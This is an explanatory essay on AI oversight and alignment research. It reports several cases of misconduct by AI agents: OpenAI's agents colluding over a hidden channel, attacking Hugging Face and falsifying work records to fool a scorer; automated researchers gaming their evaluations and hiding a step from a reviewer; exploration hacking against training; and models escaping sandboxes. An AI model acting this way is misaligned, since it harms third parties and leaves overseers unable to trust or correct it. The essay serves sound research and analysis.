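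Other evidence on giving models permission to cheat is mixed. Golechha and colleagues found no measurable benefit, and instructions that asked the model to cheat gave the highest average misalignment. They agreed with a reader that these results were too noisy to support much of a conclusion. Yudelson and Ivanov tried the opposite, hoping to make their models worse, and told them during training that cheating was evil and completely unacceptable. The models cheated less for a short time and then returned to it, without ever mentioning the instruction or becoming misaligned in other ways. If disobedience alone gave a model a bad view of itself, this training should have had some wider effect.

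More seriously, permission may hide the misalignment. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, trained models on bad examples together with various remedies, then changed the test questions to resemble the training data. GPT-4o, trained on one part insecure code to four parts ordinary helpful conversation, gave misaligned answers to fewer than 0.4% of the standard questions. When the instructions also told it to format its answers as Python code, the rate was 22%. After inoculation prompting, instructions that resembled the training prompt could similarly bring the bad behaviour back, even if they had the opposite meaning.

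Dubiński and colleagues mostly trained on examples the model hadn't written itself, unlike in reinforcement learning. The hidden misalignment was usually weaker when they trained on the model's own outputs or included reasoning, but it didn't disappear. The remedies also reduced bad behaviour when the cues were present, so they were still worth using.

Inoculation prompting also leaves the cheating itself in place, and can make a model learn it faster. A developer who uses it may get a model that fakes test results but has no tendency to sabotage anything. The model's code would still be unreliable, and whether faking earns reward would still depend on how often the overseer catches it.

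### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, while OpenAI was testing its agents' hacking abilities, the agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI let two staff members of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, and a researcher from Redwood Research spend six days at the company investigating. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) is the fullest outside account of what the agents did and why.

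OpenAI had started tens of thousands of agents on a set of hacking exercises. Each agent was supposed to work alone and exploit one specified weakness in a program. The designers estimate that they had accidentally made 30% to 40% of the exercises impossible. Agents with impossible tasks began to look for ways to cheat, and some found that they could leave messages for one another. About 1,200 agents used this channel to exchange more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 took part in the attack.

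Within hours, the agents had worked out how to produce the correct answers. But they believed that an automated scorer would read the record of their work and fail them if they had not used the specified weakness, so hundreds of them set out to learn how the scorer worked and how to deceive it. METR found that the attack seemed to be mainly a search for information about the scorer, not for answers. OpenAI had not set up any such check, so the agents could have submitted their answers and received full marks.

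Many agents wrote in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task, and took part anyway. When the attack began, 533 agents had been using the channel for at least four hours, and more than 90% of them joined in. METR's account describes one agent that recognized the activity as malicious and refused.

The most reassuring interpretation is that the agents were only trying to get a passing score. They looked for a way to deceive the scorer from the start, and attacked Hugging Face because they thought it might help. At least 20% of the agents that METR studied showed interest in falsifying the records of their work, and about 7% did so on a small scale. But when they explained this in their reasoning, they were always trying to deceive the automated scorer, not people. METR doesn't report any plan by the agents to take over.

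Pursuing a score can't explain everything, though. Some agents risked their own tasks, or deliberately gave up on them, to get information for the others. Many of these agents believed that the scorer would fail them anyway, so they had little to lose. But one with a large remaining budget hesitated, then agreed to sacrifice its run after other agents urged it to. METR found that the agents were generally inclined to help their peers. One researcher noted that OpenAI had trained agents to work together in some situations, so they may have been applying a habit of cooperation where nobody wanted it.

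Redwood Research's *The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences* argues that an easily satisfied unintended preference isn't dangerous in itself, but becomes dangerous when the best way to satisfy it is to get around the developer's control. An impossible task with a strict scorer creates this situation. The agents' mistaken belief in the scorer also led them to attempt much more elaborate cheating than they needed.

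The agents' motives made little difference to Hugging Face, which had no part in the test. The agents gained access to private databases and repositories and shared what they found, and the company had to shut them out. 80,000 Hours' *'Warning shots' for AI* calls this the first known case in which a company lost control of its AIs so badly that they did what would be a serious felony for a person. Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, called it "a major warning shot" in Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, writing in a personal capacity. Agents trying to pass a test caused serious harm, so a system can be dangerous even if it doesn't seek power.

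The incident proves that this can happen outside a laboratory experiment, but we can't estimate from it how often it does. About 95% of the agents involved were copies of one internal research model that OpenAI didn't intend to release, and they read one another's messages, so the 700 participants aren't 700 independent cases. Laboratory studies can isolate the effect of learning to cheat by comparing a model that learned to cheat with one that didn't. But they use chosen tasks and sometimes planted hints, so their results may not hold outside the laboratory.

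METR did not investigate how training had produced the agents' behaviour, so its report cannot establish whether rewarded cheating was the cause. METR also had to rely heavily on AI agents to read the enormous transcripts, and most of those agents were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, which had taken part in the attack. The investigators noticed that Sol sometimes described the attackers' conduct too charitably, and they couldn't rule out that it had misled them. OpenAI set the scope of the investigation and could remove confidential details, though METR considered none of the unmarked removals important to its conclusions.

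Redwood Research argues in a 2026 post on AI swarms that coordination of this kind could make a later takeover possible even if models remain mostly short-sighted. Agents whose only goal is to pass the current test might weaken a company's security or establish a lasting foothold inside it, which a later model with more ambitious goals could exploit. METR's investigation covered events only through 13 July. OpenAI says agents compromised more of its infrastructure over the next six days.

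## Which errors can be corrected before they do lasting harm

The harm that agents like OpenAI's can do depends on how harmful each action can be and how many actions they take before the developer notices and retrains them. In 2021, Christiano used these two quantities to define the low-stakes setting, in which a developer can fix mistakes after they happen.

### A bound on the total damage

Christiano calls a setting low-stakes when people care only about the system's average behaviour over a long time. For example, if an AI that recommends films makes bad suggestions for a week, the developer collects the complaints and retrains it, having lost only a week of good suggestions. His definition also requires that AI systems can't quickly corrupt their own training or seize resources from people, because the developer could no longer correct a system that had done either.

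Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, give Christiano's bound in a simple form. Suppose a system makes T decisions, each of which can cost at most ρ, and retraining takes effect after k decisions. If the training objective is perfect, the system's total loss compared with an aligned system is at most of order

ρk√T

"Of order" means the bound leaves out a constant factor. As a rough example, suppose that factor is 1 and the total value at stake is ρT. If each of a million decisions can lose a millionth of the total, then ρT = 1 and the bound depends only on k.

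| Decisions before retraining takes effect (k) | Largest loss the bound allows |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% of the total |
| 100 | 10% |
| 1,000 | 100% |

The bound in the last row guarantees nothing, although the real loss might still be small. The bound is also uninformative if a single irreversible decision can destroy everything, because ρ is then 1 and the formula allows a loss a thousand times the total value at stake, even with immediate retraining.

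The bound on total loss grows with the square root of the number of decisions, which makes it useful over long periods. A system that makes four times as many decisions can lose at most twice as much in total, so the limit on its average loss per decision halves. When the world changes, the system may behave badly for a while, but training on the new cases corrects it. The developer therefore doesn't have to foresee every tricky situation before deployment.

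To argue for the bound, Christiano measured each decision by the harm it would do if the system behaved perfectly from then on. These harms add up to exactly the total loss, so training that reduces them also reduces the total. Mathematicians have proved a √T limit for convex (bowl-shaped) training problems, but neural network training isn't convex. Christiano still expected something similar to hold, since whatever stops training from finding the best possible network should also hold back an aligned system. He said the experiments he knew of were broadly consistent with this.

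The most demanding assumption is the perfect objective. If training leaves the system wrong in a fraction ε′ of cases, Buhl and colleagues suggest a bound of order

ρk√T + ρε′T

With ε′ at 1% and k at 1, the second term in the example is 0.01, ten times the first. It also grows in proportion to T, so the average loss no longer shrinks towards zero. The overseer's systematic errors have this effect because retraining on the same mistaken judgments never removes them. But a 1% error rate loses only about 1% of the total, roughly what Simplicia expected of biased ratings in Davis's dialogue. Her expectation is reasonable in a low-stakes setting, provided ρ covers the worst harm one decision can do.

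One reader later argued that existing techniques were good enough to declare the low-stakes problem solved, though without anything like a formal proof. That seems premature, because OpenAI's reasoning model responded to penalties by hiding its cheating from the monitor.

### A safety case built on debate

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe in a particular setting. Buhl and colleagues, most of them at the UK's AI Security Institute, outlined one for an AI agent that is slightly better than people at AI research and works inside an AI company. They worry mainly that the agent might sabotage research, for example by faking data or hiding bugs in its code. They don't think current techniques are enough to make a strong case of this kind, but they wanted to find out what was missing.

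The agent works in a datacentre with no outside connection. Developers send it a research question, and it works for perhaps 12 hours, which replaces one or two weeks of human labour. It sends back something like a research paper, and the developers then reset the datacentre. They use debates to judge every action the agent takes, and continue training on the verdicts. A second version of the model checks the finished paper in several debates, and the developers use the paper only if it passes all of them.

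The developer has to defend four claims:

1. Training has taught the system to play the debate game about as well as possible, so that neither debater could gain much by changing its strategy.
2. A system that plays this well gives wrong answers in at most a small fraction of cases.
3. Continued training keeps the error rate low during deployment.
4. At that error rate, the system can't cause unacceptable harm.

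The last two depend on the low-stakes setting. For the fourth, Buhl and colleagues cautiously assume that the agent makes the most harmful possible use of every error the judges miss. If the agent takes 10,000 actions between resets and the error rate is 0.1%, it gets about ten bad actions. It will almost certainly fail to sabotage a paper if that requires 50, but the low error rate offers no protection if one false number is enough. Resets stop the agent from saving up bad actions over several runs, unless it interferes with the resets or its copies coordinate without communicating.

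Repeating a debate helps less if the debates tend to miss the same errors. If each debate independently missed 10% of false papers, all three debates would miss a given false paper only 0.1% of the time. But if the judges always accept a certain kind of bad argument, they will accept it all three times. Buhl and colleagues consider getting good human judgments one of the hardest parts of the case.

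Another difficulty is the obfuscated argument, which contains a flaw that neither debater can find in a reasonable time. Buhl and colleagues hope to avoid these arguments with a new kind of debate, in which one AI breaks its conclusion into smaller claims and the other estimates how likely each is to be true. This works only if small changes in the estimates don't change the final answer. When they do, the debate returns no answer, so the developer loses some performance but isn't misled.

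In the comments on the forum version of UK AISI's *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, Wei Dai asked how competitive the method was meant to be. A member of the team answered with an analogy from physics. The overseers might have only something like Newton's theory, while the AIs have worked out a better one that they can't convey through debate. The debaters might still establish that a question lies beyond the limits of Newton's theory, so the developer would know not to trust an answer based on it. The team member conceded that this is acceptable only if the developer can manage without the better theory, which may not be true in a contest between rival AIs. Dai was less hopeful about philosophical questions, where nobody can say exactly where the existing theories fail.

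### A system that avoids being trained

The first claim fails if the system engages in exploration hacking, meaning it deliberately avoids behaviour that training would reinforce. Suppose two debaters both know that an experiment is faulty, and either could win by pointing this out. If neither ever does, the judge never learns of the fault and can't reward anyone for exposing it.

The developer would see rewards rise and then level off, just as they would if both debaters had reached their best play. But the second claim's limit on errors applies only to systems that actually play well. More training during deployment doesn't help, because the system can go on avoiding the same behaviour. Buhl and colleagues call this a major gap in their argument.

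Some evidence suggests that language models could do this. In *Exploration Hacking*, Jang, Falck and colleagues (2026) trained models to underperform in particular ways, and these models then resisted reinforcement learning on biosecurity and AI research tasks while doing related tasks normally. Because the models had been taught to resist, the result doesn't show how likely ordinary training is to produce such a model. But the researchers also found that current frontier models sometimes reason explicitly about limiting their exploration when they know enough about their training, and do so more often when they pick up this information indirectly from their surroundings.

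Buhl and colleagues list several possible ways to detect exploration hacking. A developer could sample many answers from a trusted model and keep the best, to estimate how well the model in training should perform. The developer could also freeze one debater and keep training its opponent. If the frozen debater's rewards hardly fall, it probably wasn't holding back. The researchers strongly expect that developers will also need new methods for examining a model's internals.

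One commenter on the forum thought the safety case needs an unrealistically complete solution to exploration hacking. The solution would have to make the AI reveal anything it knows that people could check, even an arbitrary password that trial and error would never find. An AI that reliably did this would already be close to aligned, so the safety case may assume most of what it is meant to prove. However, the commenter thought developers could probably handle particular cases at limited levels of ability.

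Another commenter expected the debaters to persuade the human to let them out. One of the researchers agreed that the fourth claim was the weakest, and that they should have stressed the chance that the safeguards wouldn't hold. People might be talked out of them, or the agent might interfere with its own continued training. The researcher still expected a period in which security measures could deal with such problems and debate would be important for catching subtler sabotage.

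### Whether anyone would see the failure coming

In a comment on a forum post about Kenton and colleagues' *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024), Joe Collman doubted that researchers would know when debate was about to fail. Before work on debate produced a method that worked, he expected it to produce one that seemed to work but failed catastrophically. He knew of no research that would show in advance when this would happen, and no principled argument that an AI couldn't suddenly acquire a dangerous ability.

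Fabien Roger argued that unless an AI can avoid exploring during training, it has to be as convincing as it can on most questions, even if it is plotting against its overseers, because training would remove any other behaviour. He therefore guessed that debate would be good enough in low-stakes settings against schemers slightly more intelligent than people. He thought researchers could test this by training AIs to sabotage research in fields similar to alignment and seeing whether their countermeasures catch the sabotage.

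Roger's test would be useful because researchers could run it on problems where they know the right answer and failure would do little harm. But a pass would apply only to systems about as capable as the ones they tested. In Engels and colleagues' games, the overseer did worse as its opponent grew stronger. Roger's argument also assumes that AIs don't engage in exploration hacking, so his test would have to include AIs that try it.

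Rohin Shah of Google DeepMind objected that Collman's reasoning would count against all alignment work, because some dangerous failures will always remain. Car engineers who introduced seat belts mostly didn't worry that drivers might take more risks in response, and cars still became safer. Collman replied that crashes give engineers repeated chances to correct their estimates, whereas people may not recover from one AI failure. Fixing the problems people understand could then reduce their fear much more than it reduces the danger.

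Shah doubted that fear was holding developers back much. He thought stopping all work on building safe AI would have very little effect on how fast AI advances. He also put the chance of a complete ban on frontier AI research below 5%. Collman didn't find this estimate foolish, and thought they disagreed mainly about how necessary such strong measures are. If Shah is right about the politics, giving up on debate wouldn't make developers much more cautious. This doesn't answer Collman's complaint that nobody can say where debate would fail.

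### Harm without a sudden act

A low-stakes setting rules out sudden disasters, but a disaster can still develop slowly. Christiano imagined a world with so many safeguards that any big change takes thousands of small steps spread over thousands of days. Even in that world, AI could do enormous harm if people couldn't understand the steps.

The first half of *What failure looks like* (Christiano, 2019) starts from the fact that trial and error works well for goals that are easy to measure. Somebody who wants to convince Bob to vote for Alice can try different messages and see which works. Helping Bob decide whether he should vote for Alice is much harder, because no quick measurement shows whether he chose well. Powerful AI makes people better at the first kind of task much faster than at the second.

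Companies would at first use AI to make money by serving customers, but eventually they would make it mostly by manipulating customers and regulators. Investors would have advisers who make them feel that they are having an impact. Police forces would reduce the number of complaints and create a false sense of security. There would be no point at which everybody agreed that things had gone wrong, and people would gradually lose the ability to steer society.

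Frequent retraining doesn't prevent this if it uses the same measure each time. Suppose a city rewards an AI for reducing complaints about crime and retrains it every night. The AI might start by sending patrols where people need them, then discover that a longer complaint form also reduces complaints. Each night's training would make it slightly better at discouraging complaints. In the formula, k is tiny, but the loss comes from the second term and keeps growing.

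Christiano expected people to notice some of these problems and improve the measures for a while. Later the repairs would become too complicated for people, who would have to hand them to AI systems that also pursue measurable goals. In a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP, he imagined people delegating their work to 100 billion AI employees. People would then have no other way to get the work done, and the AI systems could stop them from reversing the change.

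The second half of *What failure looks like* describes systems that seek influence for its own sake. They could behave well for years, then abandon their tasks together during a crisis, when too much depends on them for people to recover.

Ben Garfinkel, a researcher on AI risk, thought history was evidence against the first half of Christiano's argument. Since the industrial revolution, people have pursued a growing number of crude measures of success with increasing intensity, and life has mostly improved. This is a fair reason for doubt, but people could usually follow what factories and companies were doing well enough to correct some of the abuses, and Christiano worries that they will lose this ability.

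### Whether losses from bad agents stay small

The economist Robin Hanson made a broader objection in *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?* on his blog, Overcoming Bias. Economists have long studied cases where a principal hires an agent whose actions they can't fully observe. The agent can earn somewhat more than the job would otherwise pay, an excess called an agency rent, and the principal gets somewhat less than they wanted. Hanson found it plausible that these losses grow roughly in proportion to the value of the work. If so, AI agents would take more as they became more capable, but people would also get more.

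According to Hanson, nothing in the principal-agent literature suggests that more intelligent agents are worse for the principal, other things being equal. Agents in its models are usually perfectly rational, yet the rents they extract are still limited. He gave the example of a twelve-year-old monarch who needs help running a kingdom, and suspected that the child would do better with more capable advisers.

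Christiano answered that his scenario doesn't require unusually large rents. Ordinary rents would let AI systems accumulate wealth and influence, and the main harm would come later, through their share of control over the future or a conflict with people. Suppose total wealth grows tenfold and AI systems end up with 60% of it. People are then four times as rich, but own less than half of all wealth. Standard models cover what an agent gains from a job, but not what it does with the money afterwards.

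Principal-agent models usually assume that the principal knows every action the agent could take. The economist Daniel Garrett explained why this matters using the example of an AI rewarded for reducing carbon dioxide. If its owner thinks the only way to do this is to capture the gas, and doesn't know of a chemical reaction that would remove it but also kill everyone, the reward could encourage the AI to use that reaction. Garrett said that such a model is easy to write down, and that economists may have paid it little attention because its conclusion is so immediate.

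Hanson's example of a young monarch is a better comparison than most formal principal-agent models because the child is less capable than the advisers. Researchers who searched the literature and asked contract theorists for help found only two papers in which the principal was less rational than the agent. Most models also assume that courts can enforce contracts, which may not be true against a very powerful AI. People might respond by refusing to use AIs they can't hold to a contract, but only if they learned in time that the contracts couldn't be enforced.

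Developers can copy AI systems cheaply, so competition between the systems could keep rents low, but more complex tasks are harder to monitor and tend to produce larger rents. These results depend too heavily on the details of each model to establish that losses will generally be small or to predict that they will be enormous. Hanson's argument is strongest where the principal knows what the agent could do and can replace the agent, conditions that also keep ρ and k small.

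### When AI systems do the safety research

Errors in safety research are hard to correct in time because the research may produce the next method of oversight. A false result written by an AI does no immediate harm, but it could convince a developer that a monitor catches deception when it doesn't. The developer may then use that monitor to train a more capable system, which may help with later research. Many decisions can depend on the error before anyone discovers it, and relying on the faulty monitor makes it harder to discover.

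Shah compares using AI for alignment research to hiring people, including people more competent than himself. One risk of hiring is that somebody's work looks good only because the manager is bad at judging it. He thinks this risk is more severe with AI, but that it calls for precautions rather than a different basic approach.

*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) reports an experiment at Anthropic on an easier version of the problem. The researchers picked ten kinds of bad behaviour that already had tests, such as deception, flattery and reward hacking. For each one, five copies of Claude Opus 4.8 read the literature, proposed training methods and tried them on a small model for up to 48 hours. The copies could see each other's code and results, but couldn't use their own answers, or those of any stronger model, as training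 data.

The researchers scored each method by how much of the gap between the untrained model and a perfect score it closed. They combined the scores on several tests with a geometric mean, which multiplies them and takes a root. A method that closed 80% of the gap on two tests and none of it on a third would therefore score zero, rather than the 53% an ordinary average would give. They also disqualified methods that clearly damaged the model's general abilities.

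The best methods closed between 26% and 96% of the gap, depending on the behaviour. All ten improved results on a test the automated researchers had never seen, and the gains carried over to models up to 4.7 times larger. When the automated researchers could improve their methods on only one test, the results didn't generalize.

Claude also beat 28 human safety researchers, who each had up to eight hours to propose a method. On deception, Anthropic reports that Claude's methods closed 85% of the gap, compared with an average of 20% for the human proposals. This overstates the difference, because Claude's best method was only 20% better than the best human one. The researchers also couldn't test and revise their ideas, while Claude's score was the best of about 150 attempts. Chen and colleagues therefore don't treat this as a direct comparison. Claude's real advantage may be price, since an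 automated researcher cost about $4 an hour and a human $150.

In another experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 tried to improve an early version of the more capable Opus 4.8. It closed 65% of the gap in 60 hours with about 2,400 training examples, compared with 72% for the released Opus 4.8. This supports the idea that weaker models could help align stronger ones. But the comparison covers only the ten behaviours, while Anthropic's training must also address problems that nobody has a test for.

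A monitor found cheating in 39 of 1,601 records of the agents' work, or 2.4%. Some agents resubmitted the same method to try to get a higher score by chance. Others built training data that imitated the tests, or hid a forbidden step from the automated reviewer. Anthropic is cautiously optimistic that the monitor caught most of the cheating, because Opus 4.8's reasoning still tends to mention it. However, the monitor and the agents were both Opus 4.8, so the monitor may have missed some of the same things the agents did. A future model's reasoning might also mention cheating less often.

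Anthropic also didn't test whether the improvements survive long reinforcement learning on other tasks, or whether the methods harmed abilities outside its three tests. Even so, the experiment is good evidence that AI can speed up safety research when people can measure success. Chen and colleagues chose these problems partly because they are comparatively safe to automate. They cite Bowkis and colleagues' argument that automated researchers can be dangerous on tasks where flawed human judgment lets errors pass, and they list scalable oversight among the tasks that are hard to supervise.

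Buhl and colleagues hope that early, carefully confined systems could do some of this harder research while a few mistakes are still tolerable. Collman doubts that systems too weak to cause a catastrophe will speed up the most important alignment research more than tenfold. If he is right, developers will want to give the work to more capable systems, whose mistakes or sabotage they may not be able to undo.

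## Why a performance gap between developers matters

A developer who gives safety research only to systems too weak to cause a catastrophe gets less of it done. If all developers are equally careful, progress is merely slower. But if a rival uses stronger systems, the careful developer has to take the same risks or fall behind. The particle accelerator example has the same problem. Rejecting the design puts a developer at little disadvantage while everybody else rejects it too, but at a much greater one once somebody approves it and it works.

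### Christiano's standard for safe AI

Christiano wrote that it is easy to avoid building an unsafe AI, because one can build a spreadsheet instead. The difficulty is how much performance one gives up. By his definition, safe AI is competitive only if it also leaves developers free to use whichever techniques work best.

He gave two main reasons for setting such a strict standard. First, people can easily tell that a safety method is uncompetitive, for example because it forbids a technique that rivals use, but it is very hard to predict how large the handicap will be, so they may convince themselves that it will be small. Second, a developer can't safely adopt an uncompetitive method alone, because the most efficient systems will then come from whoever accepts the largest risk of catastrophe.

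Christiano's benchmark is an unaligned AI that developers might otherwise build. This AI learns to predict what it will observe after each possible series of actions, then searches for the actions whose predicted outcomes a reward model rates highest. With very powerful networks, it could plausibly outcompete people decisively, and it would have a strong incentive to tamper with its sensors. The further safe AI falls short of this benchmark, the more pressure everyone will feel to abandon it and accept the risks of unaligned AI.

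His test for success is that the extra cost of safety, as a fraction of the total, approaches zero as AI becomes more powerful, even if the cost itself grows. For example, if the cost of safety equals the square root of the budget, a developer who spends 100 on an AI system spends 10 on safety, or 10%, and one who spends a million spends 1,000, or 0.1%. If safety always took 10%, careless developers would keep the same advantage however large AI systems became.

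Christiano accepts that perhaps nobody can meet this standard. He also expects society to be willing to make some sacrifice for safety, but the larger the sacrifice, the harder it will be to get everyone to make it.

### Three kinds of alignment tax

Researchers call the extra burden of making an AI aligned an alignment tax. The Effective Altruism Forum's entry on the *alignment tax* credits Christiano with distinguishing two ways to deal with it. People can find ways to bear the tax, for example by persuading developers or helping them coordinate, or they can try to reduce it.

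Leike's *Distinguishing three alignment taxes* separates costs that affect developers in different ways. Most of its examples come from InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI trained on human feedback.

| Tax | What the developer loses | Leike's example |
|---|---|---|
| Performance | The aligned model does worse at some task | InstructGPT at first did worse on some tests of translation and question answering |
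| Development | Money, computing power and researchers' time | InstructGPT cost very roughly 5–20% as much to develop as GPT-3 |
| Time to deployment | Months between having a trained model and having one that is aligned enough to release | The process took about nine months for GPT-3, and about three once OpenAI could reuse its data and code |

A developer can often make up for worse performance by spending more computing power on each task, so Leike suggests measuring the performance tax by how much more it takes. If the aligned model has to write two answers and keep the better one, the tax is 100%. If it has to write four answers on a tenth of its tasks, the average is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 4 = 1.3 answers per task, so the tax is 30%. (Leike gives 40%, but this forgets that the model would have written one answer anyway.)

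*An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (Hubinger, 2020) makes a similar distinction. A proposal is training competitive if a team with a reasonable lead can carry it out without losing the whole lead, and performance competitive if the resulting AI can do the jobs that people want advanced AI to do. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger et al., 2023) renamed training competitiveness "implementation competitiveness".

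A proposal can pass one test and fail the other. Hubinger considers a form of iterated amplification in which an overseer inspects the model at intervals for signs of deception. If the model is so hard to understand that it almost never passes inspection, the method fails the training test. If some problems require flashes of insight that large groups of people can't reproduce by splitting up the work, the method may pass the training test and still produce an AI that can't solve those problems. Hubinger also points out that doing nothing is quite safe but unacceptable as a proposal, because it doesn't reduce the danger from AI that other people build.

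Leike thinks that even a 10% performance tax might be prohibitive in a competitive market, because customers can easily switch models. OpenAI launched its image generator DALL·E 2 with stricter safeguards than Stable Diffusion and Midjourney had, and more people went on to use those two. As he acknowledges, the products differed in other ways too, so this is weak evidence that the safeguards drove customers away. He also notes that taxes discourage safety work even without competitors, because customers value a worse model less and every month of delay loses sales.

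OpenAI cut its delay from nine months to three by repeating a process it already knew. But Leike expects that process to stop working for models whose work people can't evaluate. Developers would then need a new method, which may bring back the long delay when it would hurt them most.

### Whether people could copy an unsafe AI's strategies

An unsafe AI can win customers from a safe one. It may also acquire money and influence for itself, or for an owner who doesn't control it as well as they think.

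In 2019, Christiano considered a world in which unaligned AI controls 1% of resources and people control the other 99%. His strategy-stealing assumption is that, for any strategy the AI could use to gain influence over the long-run future, a group of people with similar resources could use a comparable strategy and gain about as much. If this is true, people can expect to keep about 99% of the influence, so a small amount of unaligned AI would do some harm but would not take over.

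The name comes from a proof about games such as noughts and crosses, in which an extra move never hurts. If the second player had a strategy that always won, the first player could make any opening move and then use that strategy. Both players would then be certain to win, which is impossible, so the second player can't have such a strategy.

People can't copy an unaligned AI's strategy unless they have an AI that can carry it out. If the only AIs they can trust are much less capable than the unaligned ones, the assumption that they can copy its strategies fails. This is one reason a harmless shortfall in performance can become dangerous. The assumption can also fail where the AI's goals are easier to achieve than people's. For example, people need food and breathable air, so an AI that needs neither could threaten them in ways they can't threaten it.

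Dai argued that safety itself may prevent people from copying a subtle strategy. A safe AI is supposed to respect what its user wants in the short term, even when the user is mistaken, and an unaligned AI can take advantage of those mistakes. He thought Christiano gave the AI very narrow instructions, such as scheduling a meeting without inconveniencing anyone, when arguing that it was safe, but much broader ones when arguing that it was competitive.

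Christiano replied that he had in mind an instruction like "acquire flexible influence that I can use to get what I want". The user wouldn't have to know which resources will be useful, because the AI would have learned this from an even more capable overseer. He said the narrower agents that Dai described were only a step in training such an AI. This answers Dai only if amplification, or something like it, produces an overseer who knows what the unaligned AIs know.

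Christiano also worried that some people might hand their resources to an unaligned AI because it seemed like a good idea at the time, or might care too little about the distant future to compete for influence over it.

A recent model by the research group EleutherAI starts from equal competition and still shows a serious risk. It divides the AI systems' work on building their successors into cooperative work, which helps people oversee and correct the next generation, and uncooperative work, which makes this harder. In the central case, both kinds reproduce themselves equally well, but some cooperative work accidentally produces uncooperative successors, which developers have to find and fix.

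A simplified version shows how this works. Suppose that in each generation a share a of the cooperative work turns uncooperative by accident, and developers correct a share f of the uncooperative work. The uncooperative share then settles at

a ÷ (a + f)

If a is 2% and f is 6%, a quarter of the work ends up uncooperative. Developers would have to correct 18%, three times as much, to bring this down to a tenth. In EleutherAI's full model, uncooperative AIs also weaken the monitoring, which makes it harder to catch up once oversight falls behind. The model's central estimate is also about 25%, above the 10% that the researchers treat as high risk. The estimate falls just below 10% if accidents are half as common, or if uncooperative systems are about 30% worse at reproducing themselves.

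The researchers call the 10% line somewhat arbitrary and don't present the central estimate as a forecast. They also assume that all misbehaviour carries over to later systems, which they say is not true today. The useful result is that people can lose control without any disadvantage in direct competition, as long as cooperative AI often becomes uncooperative and uncooperative AI hardly ever becomes cooperative by accident.

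### How a difference in growth adds up

If unaligned systems also grow faster than everything else, even a small group of them can eventually dominate. Let p be their starting share of resources, u their yearly growth rate and s the growth rate of everyone else. They reach half of all resources after

ln((1 − p)/p) ÷ ln((1 + u)/(1 + s)) years

| Starting share of unaligned systems | 25% growth against 20% | 200% growth against 100% |
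|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 169 years | 17 years |
| 1% | 113 years | 11 years |
| 10% | 54 years | 5 years |

The starting share matters less than one might expect. Reducing it from 1% to 0.1% adds 56 years in the slower case but only about six in the faster one. All of these growth rates are far above the world economy's current rate of roughly 3%, so the table illustrates how quickly an advantage can compound and isn't a forecast. It also assumes that nobody steals from, taxes or shuts down anyone else.

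In the faster case with a 1% start, people would end up with more than 2,000 times what they had. But they would no longer hold most of the resources, as in Christiano's reply to Hanson.

A one-off loss is much less serious than a permanent difference in growth rates. If unaligned systems with 1% of resources double their holdings once and then grow at the same rate as everyone else, their share rises to about 2% and stays there. Development costs can be a one-off loss, but a performance tax that makes every later investment less productive can slow growth for as long as it lasts.

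### How many months a leader has

A delay also puts a developer further behind when AI is improving quickly. Suppose the length of the tasks AI can do doubles every four months, which is roughly the recent pace. If two developers are level and the more careful one pauses for m months, the other gets ahead by a factor of 2^(m/4). After two months, the factor is 1.4, so if the careful developer's AI can do tasks that take a person ten hours, the rival's can do tasks that take 14. After a year, the factor is 8, and the rival's AI can do 80-hour tasks.

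If AI starts to speed up AI research, the doubling time may fall, and the same delay would then cost more.

| Delay | Doubling every four months | Doubling every two months | Doubling every month |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 days | 1.06 | 1.13 | 1.3 |
| 2 months | 1.4 | 2 | 4 |
| 3 months | 1.7 | 2.8 | 8 |
| 1 year | 8 | 64 | 4,096 |

How long a developer can pause without falling behind depends on its lead. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, estimated in October 2025 that the best models whose weights anyone can download were about three months behind the best models overall. If this still holds, a leading developer that stopped for more than three months could fall behind AI that anyone can run. However, the estimate is a year old and relies on benchmark scores of published models. Companies also have better models that they haven't released, so their lead over downloadable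 models may be longer, and their rivals may be closer than outsiders think.

Cohen and Christiano disagreed about this in their discussion of debate. Christiano thought that if a developer's AI could easily kill its operators to win a debate, somebody else's AI would probably have killed them already to take their money. A method that is safe but uncompetitive would therefore be useful mainly if one developer had a very large lead or AI improved very suddenly.

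Cohen thought it fairly likely that the leaders, among whom he named DeepMind, OpenAI, the United States and China, would be far ahead. He expected the next best project to need at least months to catch up. For a few months, and perhaps more than a year, he thought one or two teams would probably have an AI powerful enough to kill everyone while nobody else had anything more valuable than a worker on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website that pays people for small online tasks. A team with that much time could keep its AI under careful control without needing to match a competitor.

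Christiano expected many people to have much more valuable systems than that before anyone's AI could beat a person in a fistfight. Another participant pointed out that the machine learning behind Google Search was already worth more than such a worker. Cohen then corrected himself, saying he had meant that other systems would be no better at killing, at least where the AI or its operator had to hide what it was doing. He became less confident in his position and suggested separate research plans for the two possibilities.

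Events have contradicted the first version of Cohen's forecast, since many companies now sell very valuable systems and none can kill everyone. The corrected version is harder to judge. OpenAI's agents caused serious harm at Hugging Face long before any AI could take over the world, so dangerous abilities seem to arrive gradually. But the agents came from one of the leaders that Cohen named, so we can learn little from the attack about how far behind the other developers are.

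### What developers gave up in 2026

Developers accepted some delays in 2026 after finding failures in their own systems. Alex Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that OpenAI paused part of its training in August and moved resources into safety after an unreleased model escaped its restricted environment. For two weeks, OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning intended for its next products, and it kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August. Anthropic reported on 31 August that it had halted external tests of its models' hacking abilities and paused its higher-risk training environments for several weeks.

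In September, one of OpenAI's research models used a configuration error to get limited access to the internet, and the company stopped training its most capable models. It resumed 11 days later, on 1 October, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. Even if the pause had stopped all of OpenAI's progress, the company would have fallen only about 6% behind at the four-month rate.

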